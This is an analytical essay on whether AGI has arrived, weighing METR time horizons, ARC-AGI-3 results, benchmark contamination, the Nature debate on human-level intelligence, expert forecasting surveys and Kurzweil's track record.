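METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, mostly in software. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

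p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later updates report an h of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (2025) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026.

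METR can't tell how far above 16 hours the true time horizon lies, because it has too few long tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR calls all values above 16 hours unreliable, so until it adds longer tasks, the time horizon is a poor measure of how much better the newest models are.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. In METR's original study in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon and the same β would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is only a rough guide because it extends the curve a long way, but it suggests why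 a system that can sometimes finish two days of work may need somebody to check it.

### Where the systems still fall short

Ordinary office work on a computer is harder for these systems than their mathematics scores would suggest. By OpenAI's own figures, its new model Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra is much faster, but its score is only seven points higher.

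AI systems are also weak at doing research without help. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Although these are only two cases, they fit a difference between FrontierMath and research: somebody has already chosen each FrontierMath problem and knows that it has an answer, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth asking and whether the answer is any good.

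Evidence about physical work is thinner. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive, but sorting parts is a single task in a familiar place. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen might involve 50 steps. If a robot had a 96% chance of completing each step and couldn't correct mistakes, it would finish only about 13% of the time (0.96^50). Definitions of AGI that cover only intellectual tasks leave this problem out.

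The systems also learn very little from their own experience after training. The adapter preserves what a model works out during one game, but that is different from becoming a better player over the years. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Simple memory settings had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 results, which suggests that software around the model can make up for some of this weakness, though probably not all of it.

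High scores don't guarantee usefulness either. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but wrote that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using an older model from another company for most of his work. This is one person's impression, but a benchmark does cover only part of what people want from a system.

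### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Four researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science at the University of California San Diego think these shortfalls don't matter. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

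Their argument is that people should judge machines as they judge one another. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands something. People infer it from what she says and does, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. Johnson, who described the argument for the university, sets out three tiers of evidence:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read and write and hold an adequate conversation.
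2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that language models have reached the first two levels. They don't require models to reach the third, because hardly any people do and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence.

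Evidence for the first level includes a March 2025 experiment by another group at the same university. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was which. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who uses internet slang, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. The experiment shows that a model can pass for a person in a short, casual conversation, which is impressive but a fairly small part of what people can do.

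Chen and colleagues answer many objections by pointing out that people have the same defects. People have false memories, much as models make things up. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, so it didn't set its own goals any more than models do.

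The argument's weakest point was its timing. A month after the comment appeared, every leading model scored below 1% on games that ordinary people can usually finish in minutes. The standard harness made the models look worse than they were, but that alone can't explain such low scores. Learning an unfamiliar game is surely part of general intelligence, so the claim was probably premature in February. By September, this objection to the claim was much weaker.

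ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, while calling Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

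This is consistent, but it makes the foundation's position hard to refute. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from before the launch, says every version of the test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". As long as designers can find such tasks, machines lack something. But a test built around the weaknesses of current models exaggerates how far those models are from human abilities overall, because it leaves out what they already do well.

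### Replies to the claim

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. In his view, establishing that AGI exists would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

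No machine could meet that condition, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The condition would also seem to imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons. Vannacci also makes the models sound better understood than they are. The fact that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it solves an unfamiliar puzzle, just as the fact that evolution favours reproduction doesn't explain how the eye works. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, says, "we do not understand why we were successful."

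In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A large enough table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, he argued, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When people judge one another, they know that the other person has a human brain and isn't cheating. They don't know this about a computer, so he thinks it is reasonable, not biased, to ask for more evidence from a machine.

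Maudlin's table is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but it is less useful as a hypothesis about any real system. A table that covered only conversations of 100 words, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10^470 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A system that fits into a data centre and copes with new games must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers. Maudlin accepts that the table is impracticable and says his point is conceptual. His objection is also about whether a machine is really intelligent, not about what it can do.

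Daniel Story found an inconsistency that concerns performance. Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Yet they call critics' demand for a body "anthropocentric", although their own definition takes human beings as the standard. Story seems right about this. Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by limiting the definition to intellectual tasks, as many others do, but their conclusion would then apply only to a narrower kind of AGI.

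Will Conner objected to the comparison with the Oracle. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. He thinks this requirement might exclude language models even in principle. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it doesn't exclude them in principle, because players have to discover the goal. But the instructions tell the model to win, so it works out what winning consists of rather than choosing its own purpose.

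Elisa Freschi thought the chess master was a poor answer to the point about learning. She thought a model needs so much more text than a child hears that the two must learn in different ways. That is quite likely, but it counts against AGI only on definitions that include efficient learning, as ARC Prize's does. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learned new games with fewer actions than people, though only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

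### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith reject benchmark evidence more generally. They argue that scores are high mostly because the training data contained test questions or close copies of them (contamination) and because developers optimised for the tests.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from software projects. A program counts as solving a problem if its code passes the project's own tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of 500 of these problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

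Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct code make it look worse. About 82 problems, or 16% of the selection, were flawed. If none of these could be solved without having seen the answers, the highest possible score without memorisation would be 84%, and the best models were already near 80%. So the audit is a good reason to ignore differences between the top scores, but it doesn't show that the models can't write software.

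A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that was never public. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith call this contrast striking but admit that the new problems were also longer and harder. Nobody has separated the effect of the harder problems from the effect of contamination, so the comparison gives only an upper limit on the latter.

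There is stronger evidence that models were trained on questions from some multiple-choice tests of knowledge. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

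Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. ARC Prize has found the same problem in its own earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of puzzles in which each colour appears as a number. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct pairings. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the training data. Developers could also have had a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, then trained it on the solutions. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones.

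### The prediction of failure on new material

Landgrebe and Smith predict failure on constantly renewed material, and they think it is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Apple researchers. In that study, the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science, so a lack of training examples can't explain the failure. Solving it with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The study shows that the models made mistakes in very long solutions, which is a different weakness from failing on new material.

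ARC-AGI-3 is a much better test of the prediction that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data, because its scored games are private and have different rules from the public ones. A grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours has about 10^4,932 possible states, so no training data could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. If the prediction were right, machines would have gone on scoring about 0.5%. Landgrebe and Smith's paper is dated October 2026, a month after Astra's result, but doesn't discuss the test.

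The games in the foundation's open competition are even better protected, because the programs that play them run without an internet connection. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games. In the parallel ARC-AGI-2 contest, the best score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%. The Austrian winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, describes their system as inferring the rules of unfamiliar picture puzzles from a few examples. These scores are evidence against the idea that programs can succeed only on material they have already seen. They aren't evidence of general intelligence, because the teams designed these systems for one kind of task.

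Companies may have trained their commercial models on thousands of games they made themselves in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation tries to test only systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it can't rule out such training because it can't inspect a company's training data. Such training would make Astra's score less impressive, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each new game rather than recall them.

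Other results fit Landgrebe and Smith's view better. Many cheaper models do well on the older puzzles but almost completely fail the new games. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, scores 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from November, scores 96.5% and 2.6%. These models' high scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not mean that they could handle new problems in general, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 might not mean that either.

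Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the games don't have the sort of novelty they mean. Each game's rules stay fixed during play, whereas the processes they consider impossible to model keep changing in character. Their prediction could then still be true, but it would be much harder to test. They would have to describe in advance a task that people can do, that keeps changing in the relevant way, and that machines will still fail at in ten years. ARC Prize may provide such a task. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

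### Whether engineers need a theory of the brain

ARC-AGI-3 tests almost exactly the brittleness that made Allen and Greaves pessimistic about building AI without a theory of the brain. The best models overcame it within months, without any new discovery about the brain. Allen and Greaves could still argue that the remaining abilities, such as lasting memory and good judgement in research, will require brain science. But they would now need to give a specific reason why those abilities are different. It isn't enough that programs currently lack them, because programs also used to lack the abilities they have now.

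The brain may have contributed more than this suggests. Developers trained their models on an enormous amount of human writing, including explanations, arguments and solved problems. The models may have picked up methods of thinking that took people thousands of years to develop. If so, engineers avoided having to understand the brain partly by imitating its output. That is still evidence that a theory of cognition isn't needed, but it's unclear whether the same method can go far beyond what people have written down, or reach skills that people rarely put into words.

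Mathematics may soon provide evidence on the first question. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. Faisal mentions a reported proof by OpenAI concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude. These claims need careful checking, and one of them involved a human mathematician. If they hold up, they come close to the third level described by Chen and colleagues, who thought machines didn't need to reach it.

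These systems' abilities don't affect the complexity brake as a claim about neuroscience, because a model that plays puzzle games well doesn't make a worm's synapses easier to measure.

The scores also provide little support for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is a factor of 125, or seven doublings in six months, but that rate of growth can't continue because a percentage can't exceed 100. Scores on any test that starts out too hard and ends up too easy follow an S-shaped curve, whether the underlying ability grows exponentially, steadily or in a single jump. METR's time horizon has no such upper limit and grew exponentially for several years, which makes it better evidence for Kurzweil's law. But it covers mainly software tasks, and it became unreliable just as the models began to complete tasks that take people days.

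## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Benchmarks measure current systems, so anyone who gives a date for AGI has to make a judgement about what comes next. Several organisations have asked AI researchers for that judgement. Kurzweil and his critics have also made predictions, some of which are now old enough to check.

### The dates experts give

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. Its demanding labour-market definition of AGI sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance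 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misquote, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' dates by the 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

By this calculation, the panel's estimated probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. A footnote to the results also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which definition the panelists had in mind.

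AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed the answers of 1,580. The table shows when researchers in each round expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated.

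| Answers collected | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks moved 19 years closer in eight years. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations has narrowed to 56 years, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it. This gap makes any single headline date unreliable. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 answers to both questions and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks alone. A journalist could therefore use it to report that AGI by the late 2040s was either as likely as not or fairly unlikely.

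### Possibility, date and method

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, combines the views of 24 experienced researchers with a survey of the society's community, which 475 people answered. When asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% of those who answered the question thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This result seems at first to contradict the earlier forecasts.

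Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. It does support that view, but the question was about a method and gave no date. Somebody can expect AGI in 2040 and still think it needs an idea nobody has had yet, just as somebody in 1940 could have expected much faster computers but doubted that anyone would build them from vacuum tubes. The question also didn't define "current approaches". Models that learn to reason through trial and error were very new at the time of the survey, and respondents could have counted them as more scaling or as a new approach.

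A smaller poll shows that some researchers hold both beliefs. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 68 people. But 54 people (52.4%) said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since the two groups add up to 122, at least 19 of the 103 must be in both. Presumably most of them expect the breakthrough soon.

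In the same poll, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. These figures look more favourable to current methods than the AAAI result. Opinion may well have shifted after the progress of 2026, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't tell from them how much.

### How many think AGI is impossible

Only four of the 103 Cybernews respondents (3.9%) said that AGI could not be built. They weren't a random sample of researchers, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

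An older survey gives similar evidence. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, first published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and allowed people to answer "never". Of the 170 respondents, 28 said the chance would never reach 90%, seven said it would never reach 50%, and two said it would never reach 10%. So hardly any were nearly certain that such machines would never come, though a fair number doubted they would.

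The larger surveys don't measure whether experts think AGI is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 20% chance that a panel won't have agreed by 2100 that AGI exists. That could happen even if AGI is possible, for example because it arrives in 2120, a war halts research, or the panel can't agree on what counts as AGI. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, and the type of curve it uses always reaches 100% eventually, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible is counted as expecting it in the very distant future.

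The AAAI report, which sceptics often cite, is also optimistic that human-level AI is possible. Its chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance. Expert opinion therefore gives Landgrebe and Smith very little support. This doesn't refute their argument, which depends on its premises rather than its popularity. But although many researchers doubt current methods, most of them don't agree with Landgrebe and Smith that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

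### Who answers

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which suggests that differences between those groups did not skew the results much. But people with strong views about AGI may still have been more likely to answer than colleagues of the same age, country and field.

Other biases depend on whom a survey invites. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI researchers may be more optimistic than other people about their own field, because those who thought it hopeless would have chosen another career. AI Impacts found its participants through published papers, and the leading AI companies now publish much less. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents their staff, who see new models before anyone else. The first bias should make the forecast dates too early and the second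 probably makes them too late, but nobody knows which is larger.

In the AAAI survey, 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, where the report warns that the respondents were self-selected. The 76% figure may therefore be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people.

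Company leaders usually give earlier dates than any of these samples. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune that the companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". This financial interest is a good reason to discount the leaders' forecasts somewhat, but the leaders also have information that academics lack.

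The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which a median does not show. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in all the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

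The panel's AGI question asks people to predict what the panel will say, and a majority could declare AGI too early or refuse to recognise it for years. The Forecasting Research Institute has misread a question of this kind before, and it revised its first report after readers pointed out the mistake in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*. If panelists expect 30% of their colleagues to choose a scenario as the best description of 2030, that doesn't mean the scenario has a 30% chance of happening.

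### Experts have been too slow about benchmarks

Experts' short-term forecasts have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

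One such surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and people tend to talk about the forecasts that missed. But later results point the same way. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which the Forecasting Research Institute based on a survey from late 2025, concluded that benchmark results were exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations. For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert had forecast a score of only 14% for 2026.

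AI progress also soon outpaced the forecasts of the spring 2026 panel. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that experts expected by December had already happened. If either of the recent claims about the Navier-Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis survives checking, AI will have helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem 14 years before the panel's 2040 deadline.

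80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years. This steady movement gives some support to the view that AGI will also come sooner than experts think. But forecasters who expected to keep moving their dates in the same direction should have moved them already.

But a benchmark is an easier target than AGI, because developers can train for it. Experts could have greatly underestimated test scores and still be roughly right about AGI. 80,000 Hours doesn't consider any of the five groups especially reliable, and thinks their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

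### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has kept to that date. It looked extreme for a long time. In 2016, the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave 2061 as the date for machines that could do every task. By October 2026, 48 of the 103 people in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already existed or would within two years, which is before Kurzweil's deadline. His date is no longer unusual, though it is still earlier than the medians of the larger surveys.

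His other predictions have a mixed record. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009, and they judged fewer than half true. Armstrong's volunteers judged about a quarter of the predictions for 2019 true or mostly true and about two thirds false or mostly false.

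Such different grades are possible because many of Kurzweil's predictions are loosely worded. The science journalist John Rennie argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2010 that most of them had so many loopholes that they were nearly impossible to refute. If a forecaster says a device will be in common use, a supporter can count a few million users as success, while a critic can point to the billions of people without one. But some of Kurzweil's predictions were precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, he predicted that in 2009 people would produce most text by dictation, and they didn't.

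He also forecast that by 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match his estimate for the brain of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Allowing for inflation, that is about $6,000, enough for five of the best consumer graphics cards of the time. Each performed at most about 10^14 operations per second on low-precision numbers, so together they fell short by a factor of 40. That is a little over five doublings, or about a decade at the rate of Moore's law. An error of this size does little damage to his larger argument, which depends more on continued growth than on any particular date.

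Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain have done worse. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected "effective software models of human intelligence" by the mid-2020s, and in 2010 he said that people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. The second forecast runs until about 2030, and he never specified a test for it. Nobody has produced a faithful working model of even a worm's brain, and the Blue Brain project, which promised much more, closed without producing a faithful working model of a mouse's.

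A generous reader could call the first forecast correct, because language models are software and do much of what human intelligence does. But Kurzweil expected such software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and it did not. If language models lead to AGI in 2029, he will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power, but mostly wrong about the role of neuroscience.

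### The bet with Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions has unusually exact terms because it is the subject of a bet. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each man put up $10,000, and the total goes to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor thought that human intelligence depends too heavily on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience for a machine to imitate it under close questioning.

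The test involves a computer, three people who compete with it, and three human judges. Each judge questions all four contestants in writing for two hours apiece, then says which are human and ranks them from least to most human. To win the bet for Kurzweil, the computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
2. Its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

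A two-hour test is far harder than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed for a person. The judge can return to an earlier topic, teach the contestant something new and see what it does with it, or wait for it to contradict itself.

The result will be an imperfect guide to AGI. A machine could lose by answering too quickly or knowing too much, and its makers would have to train it to deny being AI, when companies usually train their models to admit it. Even a machine that won through skill at conversation might be unable to do most jobs. But Kapor and Kurzweil agreed in advance on what would count as a win, and Kurzweil's critics complain that he rarely sets such terms.

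### The sceptics' forecasts

Allen and Greaves made few predictions that can be checked before 2045. Their central prediction was that human-level AI would not arrive by then. Interpolating between the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2045, so the typical expert on the panel thinks Allen and Greaves are more likely right than wrong. AI Impacts' date of 2042 for all tasks implies that they are more likely wrong. The institute's panel gives much less support to their remark about the end of the century, with only about a 20% chance that no majority will have recognised AGI by 2100.

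Allen and Greaves's view of AI as brittle was accurate for the programs of 2011, but within fifteen years it was badly wrong as a guide to what engineers could build without a theory of the brain. They named no ability that programs would still lack in 2020 or 2030, so readers could not tell early on whether the argument was failing. Kurzweil's vaguer predictions have much the same fault.

In June 2020, Fjelland wrote that AI for particular purposes had made impressive progress but that people had not come much closer to AGI. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for after seeing a few examples. By 2025, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so by that standard Fjelland's assessment quickly went out of date.

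He could defend it by his own standard, because language models still don't grow up in a human culture. But by that standard, no increase in what machines can do would count as progress unless they also grew up in one. His further claim, that AGI is impossible in principle, sets no date, so events could refute it but never confirm it. Every year without AGI is equally compatible with the view that AGI is merely difficult.

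### Which predictions people remember

People who doubt AGI often quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Dreyfus, who was attacking the field's optimism at the time, was right about those twenty years. Enthusiasts prefer stories about experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. Both kinds of story are true, but they don't show how often forecasters are wrong, because nobody collects the unremarkable forecasts that turned out roughly as expected.

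Some forecasts have also come true late, so sceptics can count them as failures and optimists as successes. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Machines seem to have reached that level in about 2025, about 75 years after his prediction rather than 50.

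In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered somewhat better evidence by systematically examining 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts and amateurs showed the same pattern. This suggests that many forecasters chose a comfortable distance instead of calculating a date. AI Impacts' latest figure of 2042 is somewhat suspect because it was 18 years away when researchers gave it. However, the same survey's figure was 45 years away in 2016, so its respondents have not simply kept AGI at a fixed distance.

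Forecasts that people record in advance, with a definite test, avoid selective memory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model will first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR should be able to show fairly soon which group's median was closest, provided it can find enough long tasks.
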